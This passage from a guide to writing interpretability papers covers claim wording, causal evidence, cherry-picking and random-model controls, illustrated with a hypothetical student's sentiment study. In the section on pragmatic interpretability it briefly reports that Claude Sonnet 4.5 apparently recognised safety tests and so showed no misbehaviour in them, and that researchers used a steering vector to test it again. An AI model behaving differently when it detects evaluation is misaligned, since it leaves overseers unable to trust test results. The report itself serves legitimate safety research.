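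That comes to about 160 words, near the low end of the 150 to 250 Bau Lab recommends. Each sentence serves one main purpose, and the claim comes third, early enough to reach readers who stop partway through. The numbers help readers see that the effect is substantial. Carlini found at least one specific number in the abstract of each of his favourite papers.

Farquhar opens with the achievement, so he would put the student's third sentence first, followed by why the result is hard and important, how she got it, and the evidence. Carlini usually starts with the topic and the problem, as Nanda does, but sometimes leads with the result when the topic is already very broad or the paper is for a very specific audience. That seems sensible. Somebody who works on sentiment directions would be happy to start with "two small language models judge sarcastic film reviews almost without using their sentiment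 direction", but a conference reviewer from another field needs the two sentences before it.

### The introduction

Nanda treats the introduction as a longer abstract that should make sense to someone who reads nothing else. It has one paragraph each for the context, the technical background, the main claim, the evidence for it, and its implications, and ends with a bulleted list of contributions. He tells authors not to worry about repetition or revealing the results early, since readers need to see a complex idea several times in different forms. Bau Lab similarly warns against making readers wait until page six for the findings.

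Farquhar wants all this to fit on about one page, with two to four contributions of a line or two each. He would drop the usual first paragraph on how important language models have become, because he loses focus while reading it and may miss something important in it.

Carlini treats the introduction as the start of a story that begins with what readers already believe and leads them to where the new idea makes sense. He once spent three pages persuading theoretical cryptographers that stealing a neural network's weights was a problem in their own field. In another paper he held back his main message, that almost everyone evaluates the security of their models wrongly, because readers would have thought "well, not me". Few interpretability papers need this much tact. The student's readers probably believe that models represent sentiment as a direction, so she can open by agreeing with them,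 show a sarcastic review where the direction gives the wrong sentiment, and state her claim by the middle of the page.

### Explaining unfamiliar methods

The student's readers may not know what a probe or an ablation is. Nanda wouldn't define a transformer or a language model in a machine learning paper, but he would define a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector, and he puts a glossary in an appendix if space is short. Definitions that are new to the paper go in a separate section from established ones, so that readers don't confuse the two. Farquhar includes an idea in the background section only if the paper needs it, the author didn't invent it, and many readers won't know it. Foerster warns against using synonyms for a paper's own terms. If the student writes "sentiment direction" on one page and "valence vector" on the next, some readers will think they are different things.

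Carlini decides what needs explaining by writing for himself as he was six months earlier. This approach suits the student well, because six months ago she had never run a patching experiment.

Bau Lab recommends showing a toy case before the full method, such as a single prompt or a single neuron. The student could use two reviews:

- "Dreadful. I walked out after ten minutes."
- "Dreadful. I have only seen it four times."

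The probe reads both as unfavourable. The model correctly calls the one about walking out unfavourable and the one about the four visits favourable. When she ablates the direction, the model gets the plain review wrong and still gets the sarcastic one right. A reader who has followed this can understand the same experiment on several hundred reviews without further help. (She should of course say that she picked the pair because it is clear.)

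Many papers describe all their methods in one section and all their results in the next. Nanda thinks this works when the experiments are similar. When a paper relies on several kinds of evidence, as interpretability papers often do, he gives each kind its own section, because readers will otherwise forget the first method before they reach its results. ICML's *Paper Writing Best Practices* seems to conflict with this, since its checklist calls for separating an experiment's design, description, results and interpretation. An author can satisfy both by giving these separate paragraphs within one section. The student would have one section on the probe and another on ablation, each running from method to result.

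Farquhar adds that the write-up of each experiment should open with its claim and identify the exact lines or points in the figure that support it. He recommends checking the descriptions of figures two or three times, because he very often reviews papers that describe their own graphs incorrectly.

### What goes in the appendices

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, limits submissions to nine pages of main text, including figures and tables but not references or appendices. The maximum lengths Bau Lab recommends for the sections after the abstract add up to nine pages, so a paper with several unfamiliar methods will soon run out of room.

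Nanda suggests treating the main text as the highlights of a much longer paper. The student's appendices can hold her full list of reviews, the settings for each probe, and the results she cut. He doesn't think appendices need much polish, since few people read them. He also likes to use the first appendix for things that rarely get into papers, such as what went wrong, what the author misunderstood for months, and tips for anyone repeating the work.

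Anything the headline depends on belongs in the main text, not an appendix. NeurIPS tells reviewers they are "not required" to read supplementary material. The student can put the details of her random-direction test in an appendix, but the main text has to say, beside the ablation result this test supports, that ablating a random direction lowers performance by only a point or two. The main text also has to include the probe's score of 66% on the untrained model.

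### Where the advisers disagree

Bau Lab and Foerster put related work straight after the introduction. Nanda prefers it second to last, and Farquhar puts it after the method or the results. Researchers in other fields disagree too. In *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025), one author always puts related work early, while the other does so only if the paper's novelty needs defending. Readers reach the interesting part sooner if related work comes late, but putting it early addresses reviewers' doubts about whether anyone needed the paper.

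In practice they disagree less than it seems. Nanda also wants the few closest papers in the introduction, and moves related work forward when it helps to motivate the paper. He postpones only the long list of citations, much of which he thinks adds little value. Bau's course teaches authors to discuss competing solutions early and to leave similar techniques applied to other problems until the end. The student should put her related work early, because a reviewer who knows that Tigges and colleagues already found a sentiment direction will want to know what is new. Farquhar would advise her to organise it by method rather than paper by paper. For example, she could write that earlier studies found the direction with plain sentences, whereas she tests whether models use it for sarcasm.

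They also disagree about conclusion sections. Nanda finds them "often kind of useless", because the introduction should already have done their job, and says authors can skip them. Farquhar mostly agrees but notes that some readers turn straight to the conclusion. In the survey by Shiely and colleagues, 17% of researchers read it immediately after the abstract. Foerster recommends a brief recap. Carlini strongly objects to conclusions that repeat the abstract in the past tense, and wants the author to answer "so what?". Bau Lab also wants papers to end on what the work means, and warns against finishing with a list of future work, since authors get no credit for things they didn't do.

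Nanda mainly objects to repetition, so a short conclusion that adds something should be fine. The limitations of the student's work belong in the discussion, before the conclusion. She could then close with two sentences: "A direction that tracks opinion in plain text may be tracking the words. Anyone who relies on such a direction should test it on text where the words and the opinion don't match."

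## How strongly may the claim be worded?

In her draft abstract, the student claims that two small language models make almost no use of the sentiment direction when judging sarcastic film reviews. A careful reviewer will ask whether her experiments show this, and the answer depends on two or three words in the claim.

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda lists five kinds of claim that an author can make, depending on the evidence:

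- **Existence proof:** X happens in at least one case.
- **Systematic:** X happens across a wide range of cases.
- **Hedged:** there is suggestive, or compelling, evidence for X.
- **Narrow:** X is the best method in these situations, for this purpose.
- **Guarantee:** X is always true.

He mentions guarantees only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. He writes that stronger statements generally make more interesting papers but need better evidence.

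Of the five, a hedge expresses how sure the author is, while the other four mostly differ in how many cases they cover. They therefore do not form a single scale, and a claim can be both narrow and hedged. The student has tested two models on 300 sarcastic film reviews, which gives her an existence proof. If she dropped the word "two" and wrote that language models judge sarcasm without the direction, she would be making a systematic claim, and would need to test models of several sizes and families and include sarcasm from outside film reviews.

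An existence proof can still matter a lot. Nanda's example is a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence. They found that the model can compensate when researchers ablate part of it (the hydra effect again), and one case was enough to show that this happens.

Nanda's list helps the student decide how many cases her claim should cover and how firmly to state it, but not which verb to use. She could write that the direction *predicts* sentiment, *affects* the model's judgement of it, or *encodes* it, and each claim needs different evidence.

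### Association, intervention, counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such verbs using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *h* be the activity at some place in the model and *y* the model's output.

On the lowest rung, *association*, a researcher only observes. She asks whether knowing *h* helps to predict *y*, that is, whether

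p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*)

On the middle rung, *intervention*, she sets *h* to a value of her own choosing, *h*′, and compares the outputs with the usual ones. Pearl writes this with a "do":

p(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) ≠ p(*y*)

On the top rung, *counterfactual*, the researcher asks about one run that has already happened. Given that run's input and output, what would the output have been if *h* had been *h*′ and everything else had stayed the same?

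Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues assign the common methods and verbs as follows.

| Rung | Typical methods | Wording that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, lists of texts that activate an SAE feature, pictures of attention | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
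| Counterfactual | Tests of whether a part is necessary, or the only one that does the job | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

One of their worked examples is a linear probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. They accept the claim "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12" but reject "the model represents sentiment at layer 12" and "layer 12 computes sentiment", because a probe is an outside classifier and may pick up information that the model never uses.

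The student could word her finding correctly at each rung like this:

- **Association:** "The sentiment of plain film reviews is linearly decodable from layer six, with 92% accuracy, compared with 66% in an untrained copy of the model."
- **Intervention:** "Ablating this direction at layer six lowers the model's accuracy on plain film reviews from 90% to 68%. Ablating a random direction lowers it by a point or two."
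- **Counterfactual:** "The model judged 'Dreadful. I walked out after ten minutes.' correctly, and would have misjudged it without this direction."

Her evidence does not support "the model encodes sentiment in this direction".

Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual claim has three steps. The researcher works out the background conditions of the actual run, changes the one thing of interest, and predicts the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step. But the student can run the same model on the same review as often as she likes, changing only the direction, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. For a single review, that seems about as close to a counterfactual as any science gets. Joshi and colleagues reply in part that an ablation or a patch also changes how the rest of the network processes what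 it receives, so the effect may come partly from the procedure. Even if the claim about one review is sound, it doesn't extend to other reviews.

"Encodes" and "the circuit" are harder to justify because readers can take them to mean that the model needs this part, or that no other part does the same job. Patching can show that changing one set of components is enough to shift the output, but another set might shift it equally well. Following Heimersheim and Nanda, Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions. Restoring a part's normal activity in a corrupted run shows whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting it in a normal run gives some indication of whether the model needs it. An author who has done neither can at least write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

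This affects the student's headline. When she ablated the direction, accuracy on sarcastic reviews fell only from 81% to 80%. Perhaps the models don't use the direction for sarcasm, or perhaps they normally do and other parts take over when it is gone, as in GPT-2. "Judge sarcastic reviews almost without it" is true only in the first case. Her measurement supports "*can* judge sarcastic reviews almost as well without it", which is true in both cases.

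Even the name "sentiment direction" is a claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label holds only relative to the examples used to test it. If every honest text in a dataset is also formal, a researcher can't tell an honesty feature from a formality feature. In the student's 400 original reviews, the favourable ones mostly used favourable words, so her probe could have been detecting either opinion or vocabulary. In the sarcastic reviews, where the two differ, it mostly tracked vocabulary. She can keep the name in her abstract, since her readers will recognise it, but she should say early in the paper that the direction may track a review's literal tone.

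### How often do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure the problem. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two ratings, one for the rung its method can reach and one for the rung its wording implies. The *claim-evidence gap* is the number of rungs by which the wording exceeds the method:

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap between wording and evidence. The gap was one rung in 41.1% of the claims, typically a patching result described with "encodes" or "the circuit", and two rungs in 12.4%, typically a probing result described with "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so they weren't simply the result of cutting words to fit a limit.

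The kind of paper seemed to matter more. The average rate was 64% for the 16 papers on finding circuits and 35% for the seven applied ones. Seven papers is a very small sample, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Applied papers tend to describe how a method performed ("probes fail to generalise"), while circuit papers describe what happens inside the model, as most of the top-rung verbs do.

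The 53.5% figure should be quoted with its limits. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under some human supervision. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then recoded every claim from the same written instructions. The researchers had set a target in advance of agreement above 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models reached 0.66 when rating methods but only 0.56 when rating wording. In this rerun, Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, and the seven models' figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

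The coding rules also raise the rate. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that there is only one, though it may just mean the circuit that was found. Without the 12 gaps that depend entirely on these rules, the rate falls to 47%.

Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about "encodes". They put it on the top rung in their codebook, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. An author following the checklist could write that a model encodes sentiment based only on a probe, and the claim would be two rungs too high by the codebook. It is safest to avoid the word or define it at first use.

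They warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One unnamed paper in their sample described its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, much as the grokking paper did, and several groups have replicated its results. The study also involved no readers, so it estimates only how often someone could take a sentence too strongly. Nobody knows how often readers actually do. Still, the wording is easy to fix. "Ablating the direction lowers accuracy" is about as short as "the direction encodes sentiment", and a reader can check it against the figure.

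### Saying what has to be true

A verb may match the kind of evidence and still leave out an assumption the reader needs to know about. Suppose the student writes that her direction "causally affects" how the model judges plain reviews. The verb fits because she intervened, but the claim follows from her data only if the ablation did what she thinks it did.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state such conditions. An *identification assumption* is something that has to be true for a causal claim to follow from the data. The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers who estimate the effect of a treatment normally explain near the start of a paper why their data can reveal it. Each interpretability method has its own assumptions:

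- **Activation patching:** the patched parts account for every causal route to the behaviour, patching does not wake up a dormant parallel circuit, and the number measured reflects the behaviour of interest.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** the features are the model's own, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up its activity, and they don't break down into simpler ones.
- **Probing with ablation:** the concept sits in a small part of the model's activity, and the ablation removes all of it.

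Lin and Liu warn against the usual mistake with the phrase "validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as the size of a patching effect, measures what changed when the researcher intervened. Identification requires a reason to attribute that change to this mechanism rather than to another that would have produced the same number.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature and saw the behaviour change as expected. They then activated a direction at right angles to it, within the same subspace, and the behaviour changed in the same way. The first result therefore did not single out the original direction as the right one, though it would have looked like good validation in any paper. Leask and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAEs. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller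 one trained on the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE recovers a model's one true set of features.

The student's test with twenty random directions helps, but it doesn't show that her direction is the only one with this effect. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction will almost never be close to another promising candidate. To test whether hers is the only one, she would have to choose other candidates on purpose, perhaps from the two dozen sentiment-related features in her SAE.

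Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how often authors disclose their assumptions. One coder searched the main texts and found no section devoted to identification assumptions. Six papers discussed them partially and four not at all. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support, and three more partially did so. The other two clearly separated the metric from causal support, and both were about how such metrics fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

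Lin and Liu's second audit, in which two coders covered 30 papers, again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But this time the coders saw only the title, the abstract and basic details such as the year and venue. A section on assumptions would be in the main text, so finding none means very little. The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code, but people who have read only abstracts can't show that the papers are unclear. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

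They are also sometimes hard on individual papers. They fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. Yet Nanda cites the paper by Wang and colleagues for self-repair, a closely related problem.

Their recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
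2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The student's abstract already says that she used ablation, which covers most of the first two. For the rest, she might write:

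"We assume that ablating the direction removes the information it carries without damaging the model in other ways. Our test with random directions supports this. We also assume, but have not tested, that other parts of the model do not compensate for the loss. If they do, the direction matters more for plain reviews than our figures suggest, and the models may normally use it for sarcastic reviews too."

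The last sentence is the most useful. Compensation would strengthen her claim about plain reviews but undermine the stronger reading of her headline. She might not have noticed the difference without asking what would happen in each case.

Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections will become boilerplate. They answer that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, which is optimistic given how little time reviewers have. They also address the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, replying that the norm applies only to authors who use causal words. Anyone else can describe what they built and how it performed.

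### Grading the evidence in a table

Listing assumptions is one way to show readers where an argument is weak. Another is to rate the strength of each argument. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) does this separately for small and large models.

The paper defines *in-context learning* as a model's tendency to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones, and measures it by comparing the model's prediction error at the 50th token with its error at the 500th. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, such a head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The paper's hypothesis is that these heads, including some that match similar words as well as identical ones, might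 produce most in-context learning in large models.

The best evidence came from small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but none on their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. They therefore separated the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning from the stronger claim that they contribute the *majority* of it. In a table near the start of the paper, they rate the evidence for both claims in three kinds of model, and they then give each of their six arguments its own table. The table below combines their ratings for the stronger claim.

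| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No rating |
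| The same heads also do more abstract copying | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
| The mechanism explains why they should help | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
| Large models resemble small ones | No rating | No rating | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

(MLPs are the layers of ordinary neurons that standard transformers have between their attention layers. Models without them are easier to analyse.)

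The second argument shows why the kind of evidence matters as well as its strength. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model can't form one. One-layer models also show little in-context learning, but they differ from deeper models in many ways, so this correlation alone doesn't prove much. The researchers therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and appeared earlier than usual in two-layer ones. This is much better evidence than the correlation, but they still rated it "weak" for large models, where the alteration made less difference and other mechanisms might contribute.

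The table's last column shows that the case for large models, which the hypothesis is mainly about, consists of correlation, one weak intervention, plausibility and analogy. Olsson and colleagues are similarly cautious in their prose, calling their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and saying only that induction heads "might" be the main mechanism. They expected inconclusive evidence to be common in interpretability and wanted to establish a norm of publishing it anyway. The grades are their own judgement, and another group might have marked some lower, but a critic can at least dispute a particular cell.

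Later work suggests that their definition of in-context learning matters as much as the grades. Many people instead use the term for *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt ablated different kinds of head and concluded that few-shot learning depends mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry information about what the task is. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares both measures in three models. Ablating function vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance on 19 tasks, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the measure based on token position.

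The 2022 claim has therefore held up better on the measure the paper used than on the one many readers had in mind. The paper explained its choice and acknowledged that the measure did not isolate specific behaviours, but a reader who remembered only that induction heads explain in-context learning would have misunderstood what the experiments tested. If a term in a headline claim has two common meanings, the author should state the measure in the claim itself. In the student's case, "judge" means that the model names a review's sentiment when asked. She hasn't tested whether it continues a sarcastic review in the right spirit, and her headline shouldn't suggest that she has.

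### Judging by results instead

Some researchers doubt that causal theory is the best way to keep claims honest. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which can be tested today and stand in for goals that can't be tested yet. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or probing, and developing new ones only if those fail.

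Nanda explains the change with two cases in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For the first half of the year they tried to improve scores such as how well an SAE reconstructed a model's activity, and he thinks he learned little from it. Then they asked what SAEs were good for. They found that SAEs were useful for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but that probes and steering vectors worked better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already had in mind.

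In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's safety tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Researchers took the difference in the model's activity between prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real ...", and subtracted it while the model ran so that they could test its behaviour again. Nanda contrasts the success of this very simple method with the ambition to understand models almost completely, which he says contributed nothing here.

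On this view, an objective task does more than careful verb choice to keep a researcher from fooling herself. The pragmatists have a point, because the student could describe a useless result in flawless causal language.

Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic approach assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that are consistent with success on the proxy but would lead to failure on the goal. They cite SAE-feature probes that failed when the data changed, and argue that the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

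The student's results give some support to both sides. Somebody who wanted a simple monitor for hostile reviews might have accepted 92% accuracy without asking what the direction represents. The monitor would have misread most of the sarcastic reviews, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. But the student discovered this by running a harder test, without any theory of identification, and a pragmatist would have told her to run it. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly addresses the problem. They also say that nobody has yet checked whether their framework can predict failures.

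The two camps differ less over wording than they seem to. Most pragmatic results are interventions, and a paper can report them that way, for example "subtracting this vector changed the model's behaviour in these tests". In his informal talk, Nanda goes a little further, saying that the researchers seemed able to get the model "to not think it was in an evaluation". That is a claim about what the vector represents inside the model. The vector might instead have made the model less cautious in general. If so, the test scores could look the same, but the researchers would be observing a model they had altered rather than how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

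## How do you show that the evidence was not hand-picked?

The student's steering experiment produced sixty continuations, and she saved the best five. If she prints only those, her readers will see five convincingly gloomy film reviews but won't learn that some of the other fifty-five were gibberish. *Cherry-picking* means showing the examples that look best without saying how they were selected. Nanda warns in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that researchers sometimes do this by accident and that the danger is greatest with qualitative evidence such as case studies.

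Interpretability also has a standard display that shows only extreme cases, so even a scrupulous author can mislead people with it.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

To find out what a neuron or an SAE feature responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and list the inputs that activate it most. If the top ten sentences are all about cooking, they call it a cooking feature. Nobody picked these sentences by hand, but they are ten out of perhaps several hundred thousand, all from the top of the activation range.

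In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe how this display nearly fooled them. They were looking for neurons with a clear meaning in BERT's last layer, and neuron 221 seemed to have one. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. With the same model, the top sentences from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

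To see how common this was, the researchers collected the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions, and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

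The 82% is the most worrying figure because a random direction has no particular reason to mean anything, yet its top ten looked as meaningful as a neuron's. So a clear theme in a top-ten list is very weak evidence that the researcher has found something special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset puts different neighbours at the far end. People also vary in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator reporting 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. The researchers also looked for words that became steadily more or less common along a neuron's scale. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four. Some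 directions do seem to have a general meaning, but a researcher with one dataset would have counted at least ten times too many pairs. Their main advice is to use several datasets.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) later identified a more basic fault, which a second dataset doesn't fix. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, they imagine a neuron that responds to pets. They show it six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and the dogs and the cat activate it. They then score four descriptions of the neuron in three ways.

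| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit and activate, divided by the number that do either.)

Someone who looks only at the activating pictures can calculate only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet", and would have to look at the bear to rule out "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by making the labels much too narrow or much too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests, including the overlap score and ordinary correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same criticism to studies in which crowdworkers rate descriptions against top examples, and uses correlation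 over all inputs instead.

### What to show instead

The student can avoid most of this trouble with one extra table. Her explanation of the direction is that high readings mean the writer liked the film and low readings mean the writer didn't. She takes 5,000 sentences from a film forum that she has not used before and ranks them by their reading. She prints the top ten, as usual, then draws twenty at random from each of three bands. Her labmate judges every sentence without seeing its reading. (All these results are invented.)

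| Sentences shown | First example | Liked the film | Disliked it | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten highest readings | "A wonderful, joyful, perfect film." | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Twenty from the highest tenth | "Lovely. Another two hours I won't get back." | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Twenty from the middle tenth | "It opens here in March." | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Twenty from the lowest tenth | "The villain is vile, and I cheered for him." | 5 | 14 | 1 |

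Following the usual practice, she would have published only the first row, which makes the explanation look perfect. In the second row, the explanation fails for seven of the twenty sentences, four of them sarcastic. A reader can see that the explanation is roughly right and where it breaks down, which is also the subject of her headline.

She should also run the reverse check, collecting sentences whose writers plainly liked the film and counting how many get a high reading. Without this count, she could miss a whole class of favourable sentences that the direction does not pick up. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* similarly lists cherry-picking as a pitfall and recommends evaluating on random or complete slices of data and reporting the negative cases.

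The selection rule takes one sentence to state. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a good example, a method called MaxAct* that saves each feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them uniformly at random. The paper reports finding no equally detailed account of how Neuronpedia, a popular website for browsing features, generated its descriptions. The MaxAct* rule samples only from the top, so it would not have shown the student the lower rows of her table, but readers can see that limitation because the rule is stated.

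Her sixty continuations need the same treatment. She can mix them with sixty unsteered ones, have her labmate label all 120 as gloomy, not gloomy or gibberish without knowing which were steered, and report the totals. She can still print her favourite if she says that it is her favourite and puts three randomly chosen continuations beside it.

### Beating the obvious alternative

Random samples show how often a technique works, but readers also want to know whether to use it. Nanda complains that authors often show that a technique gets decent results when they should show that it gets better results than whatever people would otherwise have used. Decent results alone support only the weak claim that the technique "works at all."

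The obvious alternative to the student's probe is to count favourable and unfavourable words. Suppose the word count gets 84% of plain reviews right and the probe gets 92%, while on sarcastic reviews the word count gets 29% and the probe 30%. The result on plain reviews makes her probe less impressive, but the result on sarcastic ones helps her, because it suggests that the probe responds to much the same thing as the word count. For steering, the obvious alternative is to ask the model for a gloomy review.

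Nanda adds that authors must make their baselines as strong as they can. People tend to spend weeks tuning their own method and an hour on the baseline, which might have improved a lot with better settings or a better prompt. The student's word-count baseline, for example, should use a good word list and handle "not bad" correctly.

If she recommends her probe as a monitor, it has to outperform the word count. That comparison doesn't matter if she claims only that the model carries sentiment information at layer six, but she then has to show that her method wouldn't have found the same thing in a model that had learned nothing.

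### Untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average size and spread
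- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received fresh noise in place of each word

One study drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A large language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Many researchers treat a high score on such a test as a sign that an SAE has found meaningful features.

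In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control did little better than guessing. The smallest model's randomised versions scored comparatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as models grew. Randomised models can score well because random layers still give the same word similar activity each time, so an SAE can find single-word features in them, and these are easy to describe. For example, one feature from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes.

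The scores missed a real difference between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in the randomised versions. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from randomised ones, and that their result concerns only what can be proved from the average scores.

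Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the direction of every feature at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. The partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The partly random SAEs did learn something, so these results don't show that training is useless, but readers can conclude very little from a score of 0.90 if the author doesn't also report the 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. With realistic feature frequencies, three of the four SAE types they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.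 The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies the whole method to the real model and to *B* randomised copies, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (*B* + 1)

The student has only one untrained copy, so the smallest *p* she can get is 1/2, no matter how far her 92% is above the copy's 66%. With twenty copies, the smallest possible *p* would be 1/21, or 0.048, and with a hundred it would be 0.0099.

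Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks with 100 randomised models each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes at every layer easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models, although the later layers were moving in the right direction.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised models.
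- **Locations of places, in a small Pythia model.** Before the first layer, the embeddings of place names already predicted latitude and longitude fairly well, accounting for about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers slightly improved it, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead.

The last case shows that a real effect can pass. The first case is uncomfortably close to the student's, so she has good reason to train another hundred probes before she relies on the 26-point gap.

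Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher can also run controls without retraining the model, by randomising a single block of the network, rotating the activity at one layer, or shuffling the labels. Each control tests something different, so an author should say which one she used.

### When the control is too easy

A control can also give false reassurance. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, advises researchers to put the control through the whole analysis, including any selection. The student chose layer six after looking at all twelve, so the student should also choose the best layer from each untrained copy.

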